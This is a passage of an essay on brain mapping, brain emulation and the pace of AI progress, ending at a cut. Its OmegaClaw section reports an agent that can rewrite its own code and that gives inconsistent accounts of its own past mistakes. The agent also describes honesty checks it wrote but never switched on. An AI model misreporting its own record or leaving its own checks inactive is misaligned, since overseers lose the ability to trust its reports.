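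The mouse sample comes from MICrONS, a project funded by the US government. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) describes how the team filmed the activity of around 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the same piece of brain. The map covers only about a five-hundredth of the brain. It contains more than 200,000 cells, but not all of them are neurons, and people have proofread only some of the neurons. A whole mouse brain has around 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly's, and a human brain has 1,200 times as many as a mouse's.

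### What a whole mouse connectome would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading it another $7 billion to $21 billion. The work might take 17 years. Schons now thinks researchers could do it in about five years for $100 million, although elsewhere in his essay he says "low hundreds of millions."

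Proofreading accounts for most of the difference. Schons says a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to check a fly neuron, but a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more because it is far larger and has more branches. At 40 hours each, checking 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, or a year's work for 1.4 million people.

Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, reduces this work by a factor of about 80. When one part of the program proposes joining two fragments, a neural network trained on thousands of verified tracings scores how much the result looks like a real neuron. The program then rejects bad matches that a person would otherwise have to find. But an 80-fold reduction would still leave 17,500 years of work, so Schons's estimate depends on further automation.

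One way to make brain mapping cheaper is to make neurons easier to tell apart. The nonprofit E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which acts as a color-coded label. It also swells the tissue so that cheaper light microscopes can show details that used to require an electron microscope. E11 Bio (2024) expected these methods to make whole-brain mapping at least 100 times cheaper, but nobody has yet tested that forecast on a whole mouse brain.

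The US National Institutes of Health is funding smaller steps through a $150 million program. One project, with Google Research as a partner, aims to map 2 to 3 percent of a mouse brain, around the hippocampus. Schons says the program is supposed to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033, so a mouse connectome by the early 2030s looks optimistic. He extrapolates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion.

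### Why a wiring map is not a working model

A connectome shows how many synapses connect neurons, but not the exact strength of each synapse, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how easily each neuron fires, as Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* Most connectomes also include little information about the molecules in each cell and none about the hormones and other chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.

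These omitted details can reverse what a circuit does. Suppose neuron A excites neuron C through six synapses, while neuron B inhibits C through four. If every synapse has a strength of 1, the total is +2 and C moves toward firing. If B's synapses instead have a strength of 2, the total is −2 and C stays quiet, even though the wiring map is the same.

The roundworm is the best-known example of the gap between mapping a nervous system and simulating it. Forty years after researchers published its wiring, some simulations reproduce particular behaviors, but none behaves convincingly like a whole worm. Schons attributes this partly to a lack of recordings of neural activity. Even the best recordings cover only about half of the worm's neurons, for a few minutes, while the worm is held still. When it can crawl, they cover less than a third, because its head swings quickly and its body bends into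 shapes that tracking software can't follow.

Another problem is that the map leaves out some signals. In 2023 Andrew Leifer's team at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and watched which others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with.

Wiring has turned out to be more informative in the fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues published a simulation of the whole fly brain based on little more than the connectome. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that drains back toward a resting level, and it fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. Whenever one neuron fires, it changes the voltage of each neuron it connects to:

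*change in voltage = w × s × n*

Here *n* is the number of synapses between the two neurons, and *s* is +1 if those synapses are excitatory and −1 if they are inhibitory. The team set the constant *w*, which is the same for the whole brain, by trial and error. When the researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed, as it does in real flies. This is impressive for a model that treats every neuron as identical. But Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silent, and that the simulation included no flying, singing or learning.

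### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems posted a video in which a virtual fly walked toward food, stopped to clean its antennae and began to eat. According to Carboncopies, an organization that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends information from the body to the brain model, then reads the activity of a few of the model's output neurons. A real fly has more than a thousand such neurons. The brain model's signals determine whether the body turns, walks or eats, but separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The company describes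 the fly's vision as "decorative" because it has little effect on behavior, and says that learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

*The digital sphinx* describes a control experiment in which the connectome of a roundworm, an animal with no legs, drove a simulated fly body. Reinforcement learning trained an adjustable network between the worm's brain and the fly's body until the fly walked. Since the network could produce walking with the wrong animal's brain, realistic walking isn't evidence that a connectome is producing it. Eon's brain model still has some value, because its feeding and grooming signals do come from the fly's own circuits. But anyone claiming that a fly's brain is in control should try the same setup with a scrambled or unrelated connectome.

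After the male fly's map was released, hobbyists connected it to the video games *Doom*, *Minecraft* and *Beat Saber*. Mineault looked at the code behind several of these projects and found that most didn't show a full loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly, for example, had been trained so heavily on one song that it barely used visual input and couldn't play others. Some projects had retrained the connections themselves, which he says makes the map irrelevant.

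### Having all the data without understanding it

Better recordings would fill many of these gaps, but even complete data might not be enough. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience's methods on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers that people already understand. They had a complete map of its 3,510 transistors and could record every one while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

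"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated chip running video games. One test, modeled on studies of brain damage, removed the chip's transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped every game, some made no difference, and some stopped only one game. The transistors in the last group carry out basic operations that only one game happens to need, so it would be wrong to call them "*Donkey Kong* transistors." Other transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, even though they had no special role in producing it. The methods found many patterns, but none from which a newcomer could have learned how the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

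Brains may be easier to reverse-engineer than chips, since a neuron is probably more specialized than a transistor. For example, a fly tracks its direction with a ring of neurons. A patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, like a compass needle, and the wiring explains how the patch moves. But theorists had proposed this kind of ring in the 1990s, before anyone saw one in a fly. Researchers are in a much stronger position when they can check a wiring map against an existing theory than when they have to derive the theory from the map.

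The chip study also shows the difference between copying a system and understanding it, which people often confuse. Jonas and Kording ran the games on a simulated chip that enthusiasts had reconstructed from photographs of a real one. That reconstruction was good enough to copy the chip, even though Jonas and Kording's analysis didn't reveal the principles the chip works by. Such a copy would be enough for whole brain emulation, but Kurzweil's plan needed the principles.

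The developers of a language model such as ChatGPT know every connection in it, can record every unit and can repeat any experiment exactly, but that doesn't explain how the model works. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, compares this to the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring people have had since the 1980s and still argue about. He objects to calling either one a black box, because people can look inside both even though they haven't finished explaining them. That is fair, but the same gap between looking inside and explaining means Kurzweil was wrong to expect understanding to follow soon after better scanning.

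### Predicting the brain's activity

Models that learn from recordings of brain activity have done better than models built from wiring alone. In 2025 Andreas Tolias and his colleagues reported a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex. They trained a neural network on more than 900 minutes of brain activity from eight mice watching action movie clips. In *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, Weiler compares this to the way companies train chatbots, with brain activity in place of text.

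The network takes in a video and the mouse's movements and gaze direction, and predicts how strongly each neuron will respond. It also predicted responses to kinds of images it wasn't trained on, such as still pictures and patterns of moving dots. Most of the network is shared between mice, so only the part specific to an animal's neurons has to be fitted for each new mouse, which takes much less data.

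The twin learned from activity rather than wiring, but the team could compare it with the MICrONS map. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons with similar responses were more likely to be connected, even when they were in different layers or areas. Wiring can also improve predictions directly. In 2024 another team built a network with the connections of 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. The trained network predicted the responses of many of the real neurons.

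These results are good evidence that maps and recordings can produce working models, but neuroscientists disagree about whether the models explain anything. Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated that question, and whether an explanation of the brain has to include the body, in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that such models will keep improving with more data. Meta, Stanford and Neuralink each released or began building one in 2026.

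One reason for optimism is that a good model lets researchers run experiments that would be impossible on an animal. They can show the model, called a digital twin, a million images in an afternoon, find the one that should excite a particular neuron most, and test that image on a real mouse. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* adds that these models can learn from several animals at once, which suggests that the animals' brains follow some common rules. A model that captured these rules might help researchers identify them.

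Critics answer that a model can make accurate predictions after learning the wrong principles, or none. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* cites work by the computer scientist Keyon Vafa, whose team trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' paths very well. But when the team trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, the results implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed between sets of solar systems. Ellie Pavlick, who studies AI at Brown University, has a related worry about using neural networks to study the brain. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," she says in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026).

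For Kurzweil's plan, the critics' point matters more. An engineer has little use for a program that responds to movies like a mouse's visual cortex, because ordinary computer vision is already better at most useful tasks. To get a new technique from the model, someone has to work out which of the cortex's methods are worth borrowing. The digital twin could speed up that search but doesn't replace it.

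### AI has overtaken the brain models

How badly Kurzweil missed depends on what counts as a detailed model. In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, which predicts activity across the human brain when a person sees or hears something. *Introducing TRIBE v2* (Meta, 2026) calls it a digital twin, and in a very loose sense it covers every region. But it predicts fMRI signals, and each point in a typical fMRI scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. That is far from the simulation Kurzweil meant, which would perform each region's function, as Lloyd Watts's software did for hearing.

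By that standard, Kurzweil's forecast will almost certainly fail. For mice, Schons can cite only partial models of the brain, such as one with 50,000 neurons from the visual cortex. He expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s and a human brain by the late 2040s at the earliest, though the human estimate could be off by 20 to 50 years. Emulation requires more detail than Kurzweil's plan did, so useful models of human brain regions could come sooner, but they would have to come extremely quickly to meet his date.

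Kurzweil also had the order of events wrong, because so far AI has helped researchers map the brain more than brain models have helped engineers build AI. The average cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm mapped to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the drop to faster microscopes and AI tracing software. Google's earlier tracing programs used convolutional networks, whose layout itself came from neuroscience research on the cat's visual cortex.

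More capable AI could speed up the work further by proofreading connectomes, writing simulations and suggesting theories to test. Schons doubts it will shorten the whole process as much as people hope, because many steps involve living animals or chemical treatments that take a fixed amount of time. But if his dates are even roughly right, strong AI could arrive well before anyone has a detailed model of the human brain, and AI might do much of the work of building it.

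## Whether separate techniques combine or one general method replaces them

In Kurzweil's plan, engineers build general AI by combining techniques that different people developed for different jobs. In 2005 he thought the brain worked this way too, with hundreds of regions, each with its own methods.

### Specialized regions and a common cortex

The human cortex has many specialized areas. In 2016 the neuroscientist Matthew Glasser and his colleagues used brain scans of 210 people to divide each half of the cortex into 180 areas, which differ in structure, connections and the tasks that activate them. In Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, Nancy Kanwisher of MIT compares the brain to a Swiss Army knife and language models to a really great corkscrew.

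Language and logic make a good test, because many philosophers have thought that people reason in words. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned volunteers' brains while they solved logic problems. In one task they saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and had to work out the rule. In another they judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. The brain's language areas responded no more to hard deductions than to easy ones. Working out the number rules raised their activity slightly, but reading sentences instead of made-up words raised it more than four times as much.

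The team also tested two people, S.A. and G.S., who had extensive damage to their language areas. Neither could reliably tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin." But S.A. worked out 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. 39 of 40, about as well as healthy people, and both scored well above average for their age on a test of visual patterns. Reasoning doesn't seem to be a single module either. Working out the number rules engaged frontal and parietal areas that are active in many difficult tasks, while the hard deductions engaged different areas.

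An older study, *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, found that damage to language areas went with poorer reasoning. Kean and colleagues answer that a stroke often damages neighboring areas too, so two abilities can disappear together even if they use different circuits. Their answer is good, but they studied only two patients, both of whom lost their language as adults, so people may still need language to learn logic.

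A brain area can also become specialized without having evolved for its task. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so evolution has had too little time to build a region for it. Yet people who learn to read develop an area that responds to written words, in roughly the same place in the left hemisphere in each person. As with the rewired ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex, a general learning procedure seems to have adapted to the input it received.

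Engineers may need hundreds of designs if each brain area has its own method, but if the areas share a method, they need only one design and the right training, and the specialization will develop by itself. The separation of language from logic fits both possibilities. It suggests that a general system can end up with separate parts, but not that engineers must build them separately.

### Where one network replaced the parts

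Kurzweil's speech recognizer combined several programs that did the same job. Most recognizers of the 2000s also divided the job into stages. An acoustic model turned the recording into speech sounds, a dictionary listed each word's pronunciations, and a language model estimated which words were likely to follow one another. In the 2010s neural networks replaced the acoustic model and then most of the other stages. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, is a single transformer trained on 680,000 hours of audio. It transcribes dozens of languages and can translate them into English.

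Translation changed the same way. Google Translate used to combine a huge table of phrases with separate programs that reordered them and checked whether the result sounded natural. In 2016 Google began replacing this system with one neural network, and reported that the network made 60 percent fewer errors on average in tests on several language pairs.

A single network has an advantage because its early stages can learn from the final result. Suppose an acoustic model assigns 55 percent probability to "fifteen" and 45 percent to "fifty." If it passes on only "fifteen," the next program can't recover "fifty," even when the rest of the sentence makes it clear that "fifty" is correct. Engineers partly solved this by passing on several guesses, but they still tuned each stage mostly for its own task. In a single network, backpropagation adjusts all the stages to reduce errors in the final text.

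Language models took this further. One model now translates, summarizes, answers medical questions and writes code. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler concedes that he had expected specialized systems to provide such services. Researchers had spent decades on separate techniques for these tasks, and a general method replaced most of them, broadly in line with Sutton's bitter lesson.

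Some language models are divided internally. In a "mixture of experts," a small routing network sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Scientific American describes this as a way to save computation and notes that the routing is hard to train because the router and the experts depend on each other. The experts start out nearly alike and are shaped by a single training process, so they aren't separately developed techniques.

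### Where unlike parts stay separate

The Go program AlphaGo is better evidence for combination. DeepMind built it from two neural networks and a search program, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One network suggested promising moves and the other estimated who would win from a given position. The search program explored sequences of moves and scored the positions it reached:

*score = ½ × (value network's estimate) + ½ × (result of a quick simulated game)*

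In DeepMind's tests, this mixture won at least 95 percent of its games against versions that used only one of the two scores.

A year later, AlphaGo Zero merged the two networks into one and stopped using the simulated games, but kept the search. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and with search it reached 5,185. By the usual formula, that gap implies the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. The two networks could merge because both learned from the same positions. Search contributes something different because it uses the exact rules to work through possible continuations of the current game.

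Current AI agents have a similar division. A language model interprets the request and plans the work, and calls ordinary software for calculations, stored records and other things that must be exact. Kean and colleagues cite studies in which language models did much better at formal logic when they translated a problem into symbols and passed it to a separate theorem solver.

A proof checker can make an unreliable model reliable. Suppose each attempt a model makes to prove a theorem has a 1 percent chance of succeeding. If it makes 500 independent attempts, there is a 99.3 percent chance that at least one will be right (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), and the checker will find it. This won't help if the model lacks an idea that the proof needs, because then every attempt will fail.

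Parts also need a way to communicate. Most AI agents use text, but nobody knows how the brain's language areas pass information to its reasoning areas. One hypothesis is global workspace theory, in which brain areas compete about ten times a second to broadcast information to the others. According to Scientific American, the idea goes back to a 1950s image-recognition program called Pandemonium. The psychologist Bernard Baars turned it into a theory of consciousness in the 1980s, and AI researchers have since built versions of it into their systems.

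The neuroscientists Ryota Kanai and Rufin VanRullen have suggested another way to connect networks. A network that learns English places related words near one another in an internal map. A network that learns French makes a map of much the same shape, because both languages describe the same world. If you rotate one map until the shapes match, "love" lines up with "amour" without any dictionary. Kanai and VanRullen think this could also connect a vision network to a language network. If this works widely, combining parts that different people trained will become much easier.

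### Goertzel's designed combinations

Ben Goertzel, whose Novamente design Kurzweil cited in 2005, has spent decades trying to build general AI from many methods. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), he argues that a mind needs different ways of creating knowledge for different kinds of memory, such as memory for facts, skills and events. Each method soon faces too many possibilities to check, but closely connected methods can help one another, which he calls cognitive synergy. Suppose a reasoning program must make six choices with ten options each, which gives a million possible chains. If a memory of similar cases narrows each choice to two options, only 64 chains remain.

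In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) imagine a human-level AI made of ten components. With only eight, it would be badly impaired, and with six it could hardly do anything. They also suspect that a simple specialized program will beat a half-finished general one at any particular task. A team could therefore take the right approach for years without impressive results.

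The main objection to the theory is that a team on the wrong path would also have no impressive results, which makes it hard to tell success from failure. In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore added that he thought a small improvement in such a system's behavior might require an enormous change in its design, so programmers who tuned it step by step would get stuck. He proposed staying close to the human design, which evolution had already made workable. The patients S.A. and G.S. are also a problem for Goertzel's example, since they had lost a major component and could still reason normally.

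Goertzel's own systems haven't settled the matter. Novamente led to an open-source project called OpenCog, which was hard to scale up and use. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes how its developers rebuilt it almost from scratch. In 2017 Goertzel acknowledged that nobody had systematically tested one synergy he expected, between grouping similar concepts and blending them into new ones.

In 2026 his team built an agent called OmegaClaw on top of Hyperon. Goertzel, in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, describes its main parts:

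| Part | What it does | What it owes to brain research |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Hold the conversation | Networks of simple units, and loosely the idea of attention |
| Agent program | Keeps the agent running and lets it change its own code | Nothing; it copies the outline of an existing agent, OpenClaw |
| AtomSpace | Stores linked pieces of knowledge | The distinction between working and long-term memory, which comes from psychology |
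| Symbolic reasoning | Draws conclusions and revises beliefs | Nothing; it comes from logic |
| Internet and computer access | Lets the agent find information and run programs | Nothing |

Brain research contributed little to the attention mechanism used in AI. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Scientific American that people's ability to concentrate on one thing impressed him, and that he and his colleagues built a similar filter in the early 2010s. But backpropagation can't trace errors through an abrupt choice, so their filter spreads weight among the words instead of choosing one. Brain research did influence OmegaClaw's overall plan, since *OpenCog Hyperon* traces cognitive synergy to the way the brain's memory and learning systems interact.

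Goertzel says that OmegaClaw is "definitely not human-level AGI yet" and that it uses its symbolic reasoning only lightly. He is most impressed by a conversation in which the agent criticized his mathematical paper on honesty by citing its own past mistakes. The agent wrote that it had once overrated itself in five of seven beliefs and that only a colleague's challenge had exposed this, but it later wrote that the colleague had caught two. It also said it had written new checks on its own honesty but hadn't yet switched them on.

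Goertzel doesn't compare OmegaClaw with the same language models without the symbolic parts, so we can't tell how much the combination adds. He now gets fluent conversation from large networks that other companies trained, rather than from synergy among components he designed.

### Drexler's collection of services

Drexler expected general intelligence to come from a growing collection of AI services, including services that develop new services. Unlike Goertzel, he didn't think anyone had to design a single mind. In a talk on *Reframing superintelligence*, he said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" corresponds to "general" in AGI.

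*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post, makes the main objection, arguing that training a new system for every task wastes money. Suppose automating a hundred tasks separately costs $1 trillion each, or $100 trillion in total. If a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the total falls to about $1.1 trillion. Progress also becomes far more sudden, because no task is automated until the first $999 billion has been spent, and the next $100 billion automates all hundred. The post adds that real models become general gradually. It estimates that going from a few valuable tasks to almost all of them would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation.

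Drexler accepts that general models are more useful than he expected, but he still thinks specialization will pay. AI Prospects' *Orchestrating Intelligence*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter, gives his economic argument. Training cost is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of training data, and larger models need proportionally more data:

*training cost ∝ size × data ∝ size²*

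A model a tenth of the size therefore costs a hundredth as much to train. A developer could train a hundred models with 50 billion weights each for the price of one with 500 billion, and the hundred models would have ten times as many weights in total.

This overstates the gain, because each of the hundred models would have to relearn English and much else they share. Each would also need experts to choose its data and test it. Drexler acknowledges the second problem and says spending money has so far been easier than coordinating people. He expects AI to take over much of the coordinating. His example is Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

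Drexler later summarized his views in AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he writes that systems with several components "have become dominant." He was largely right about how people would use AI, but less so about where the components would come from. Three agents may provide separate services by planning, writing and reviewing a program, but they are often copies of one model with different instructions. Kurzweil's plan needed techniques that engineers had developed separately. In current agents, the clearest examples of such techniques are mostly conventional software, such as databases and proof checkers.

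Some researchers expect more specialization. In a paper abstract reprinted in New Savanna's *The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future* (2026), Yann LeCun and three colleagues question whether even humans are truly general and argue that AI must embrace specialization.

### When ten parts all have to work

Combining parts can also make gradual progress look sudden, as in a ten-step task that a single mistake ruins. If a job needs all ten of its parts, each part works with probability *p* and their failures are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰:

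| Each part works | The whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Customers would probably ignore an assistant that succeeds 11 percent of the time but might pay for one that succeeds 90 percent of the time. Researchers dispute whether this arithmetic explains the reported jumps in AI models' abilities.

A single discovery can look decisive only because people have already improved everything else. Suppose a job succeeds only when ten independent parts all work. If nine parts work 99 percent of the time and the tenth works 10 percent of the time, the job succeeds 9 percent of the time. A discovery that raises the tenth part to 99 percent raises the job's success rate to 90 percent. If the other nine parts worked only 80 percent of the time, the same discovery would raise the success rate from 1 percent to 13 percent. Accumulation and a single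 breakthrough can therefore both be fair descriptions of the same history.

The figures change a lot when failures aren't independent. If all ten parts use the same language model, they may all misread the same instructions. In the extreme case, every part fails on the same fifth of jobs, and the whole succeeds 80 percent of the time rather than 11 percent. The whole would then improve at the same rate as its parts, with no apparent jump.

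Parts can also work less reliably together than they did in separate tests. A part that works 95 percent of the time on clean data might work only 85 percent of the time on the output of the part before it. If all ten parts became that much less reliable, the whole job would succeed about 20 percent of the time instead of 60.

The formula also assumes that nobody catches and corrects mistakes. Suppose each part works 80 percent of the time, but a checker spots every failure and allows one independent retry. Each part then succeeds 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.2²), and the job's chance of success rises from 11 percent to 66 percent without any improvement in the parts. Checkers this good exist for formal proofs and some kinds of software, but not for most decisions in running a company.

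## Whether AI progress has been gradual or sudden

If strong AI is coming by accumulation, we should see many contributors making mostly small advances, with rivals close behind the leader. A single breakthrough would be one very large advance, and the team that made it would stay ahead until others worked out how to repeat it. Under recursive self-improvement, advances could stay small but come faster and faster.

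| | Accumulation | Single breakthrough | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in ability | Mostly small | One very large | Any size, but closer and closer together |
| Who takes them | Many teams | One team | Increasingly, AI |
| Rivals | Months behind | Far behind until the idea spreads | Further behind over time, unless they can copy |

It also matters whether the sudden change is in the inputs to AI, such as money and chips, in the ability of the best systems, or in the results people get from them. A company that spends ten times as much on training may get a sudden rise in ability without any new idea. Ability that rises steadily can still produce a burst of results when it reaches the level that many problems require.

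### Jumps in earlier technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate, made in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years, called those of a hundred or more "large," and called a jump "robust" if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

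The group examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced all of those. Some examples:

| Event | Measure | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which any material superconducts | 140 |
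| Eli Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 10 to 25 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in recognizing images | less than 10 |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Elo rating | no jump of 10 or more |

About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied had at least one large, robust jump. But it had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, lists big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and estimates that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

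The size of a jump also depends on what people measure and how they extend the trend. Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in energy per weight, but not clearly in energy per dollar. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships shows eleven jumps between 1637 and 1876 if we expect linear or exponential growth, but none if we expect growth that speeds up in a particular way.

The study suggests two very different base rates for AI. Large, robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of a typical trend, which would make one in the next decade very unlikely. But they also made up 1.4 percent of new data points, and AI companies release perhaps twenty notable models a year. If each model had a 1.4 percent chance of being such a jump, the chance of at least one in a given year would be 25 percent.

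AlexNet led most of the field to change methods, but its improvement was too small to meet the study's threshold. The lowest error rate in its contest had fallen from about 28 percent in 2010 to about 26 percent in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to about 15 percent in 2012. At the previous year's rate, that improvement would have taken more than four years, so it came a little over three years early.

### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

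*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that small models lack and larger models have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating the small models' results. On arithmetic problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they had about 13 billion weights, and then scores rose sharply. On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with up to roughly 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion or more did far better.

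Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued a year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps came from the way answers were scored. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it will get the whole answer right 3 percent of the time. At 90 percent per digit, it will get the whole answer right 59 percent of the time. A job with ten necessary parts can suddenly start to succeed for the same reason. Over the same improvement, the average number of wrong digits falls smoothly from 2.5 to 0.5.

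When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jump disappeared. With a larger set of test questions, they also found that even the small models did better than chance. Across a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

Wei replied in a blog post that people often want an exact answer. An accountant has no use for a sum with one wrong digit. Both sides can be right, because the model's accuracy on each digit improves gradually while the useful results arrive suddenly.

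Later work explained some jumps but did not eliminate them all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On several tests, scores were no better than guessing until prediction error fell below a certain point, even when the scoring gave partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and found that the ability appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would. In some cases, they could use this to predict the jump in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

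A network can also change abruptly during training. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that transformers form "induction heads" during a short stretch of training. These are parts of the attention system that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. During the same stretch, the models get much better at using earlier text. The training method stays the same throughout, so the sudden improvement doesn't require a new discovery.

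Some jumps in ability are real, but each involves one skill or a small group of related skills. A model with 70 billion weights that suddenly does well on an exam may still fail at many other tasks. A single breakthrough would have to produce most human abilities at once, and nobody has found a size at which language models gained them together.

### Longer and longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has a measure of progress that covers a wider range of ability than one exam. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the team starts with more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times how long skilled people take to do most of them. It then runs an AI on each task several times and fits a curve that links the human time to the AI's chance of success. In a simple form:

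*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)*

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *b* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The AI's "time horizon", *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *h* is 2 hours and *b* is 1, the AI will finish 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour ones. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. On tasks they can do, AI agents are usually several times faster than people.

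METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fit the data much better than a straight line or a curve heading for infinity. Progress then sped up:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes | |
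| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.2 times as long |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 2.1 times as long |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 2.5 times as long |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers. From o3 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 6.5-fold in ten months, doubling roughly every three and a half months. The comparison is approximate because METR changed its set of tasks during this period, but *METR Time Horizons* reports the same doubling time for recent models.

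None of these steps is large by AI Impacts' standard, which requires a jump of ten years' progress at the previous rate. The biggest step, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, made about nine months of progress at the old rate in a little over two months, so it came roughly half a year early. However, the standard is extremely demanding in a field this fast. With a doubling every seven months, a ten-year jump would multiply the time horizon by about 145,000, taking an AI from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person seventy years of full-time work.

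Some of the increase came from greater inputs, such as computing power. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026. More revenue pays for more chips. A company that increases its computing power this quickly can get steady exponential growth in ability even when each further improvement is harder to find.

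The measure has two serious limits. METR chose tasks that a computer can grade, and AI does noticeably worse when people judge the whole piece of work. The measure has also become less useful just as progress has accelerated. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a bigger jump after that could have gone unmeasured.

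Lewis (2026) also raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. Going from 60 to 70 percent on a test may take a tiny or an enormous improvement. Lewis thinks the scores can show that one model is better than another, but not whether the improvement was a leap. Task length at least uses a unit that has a meaning outside the test, but nobody knows whether going from one hour to two is as big an improvement as going from one week to two.

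### A doubling of pace at Anthropic

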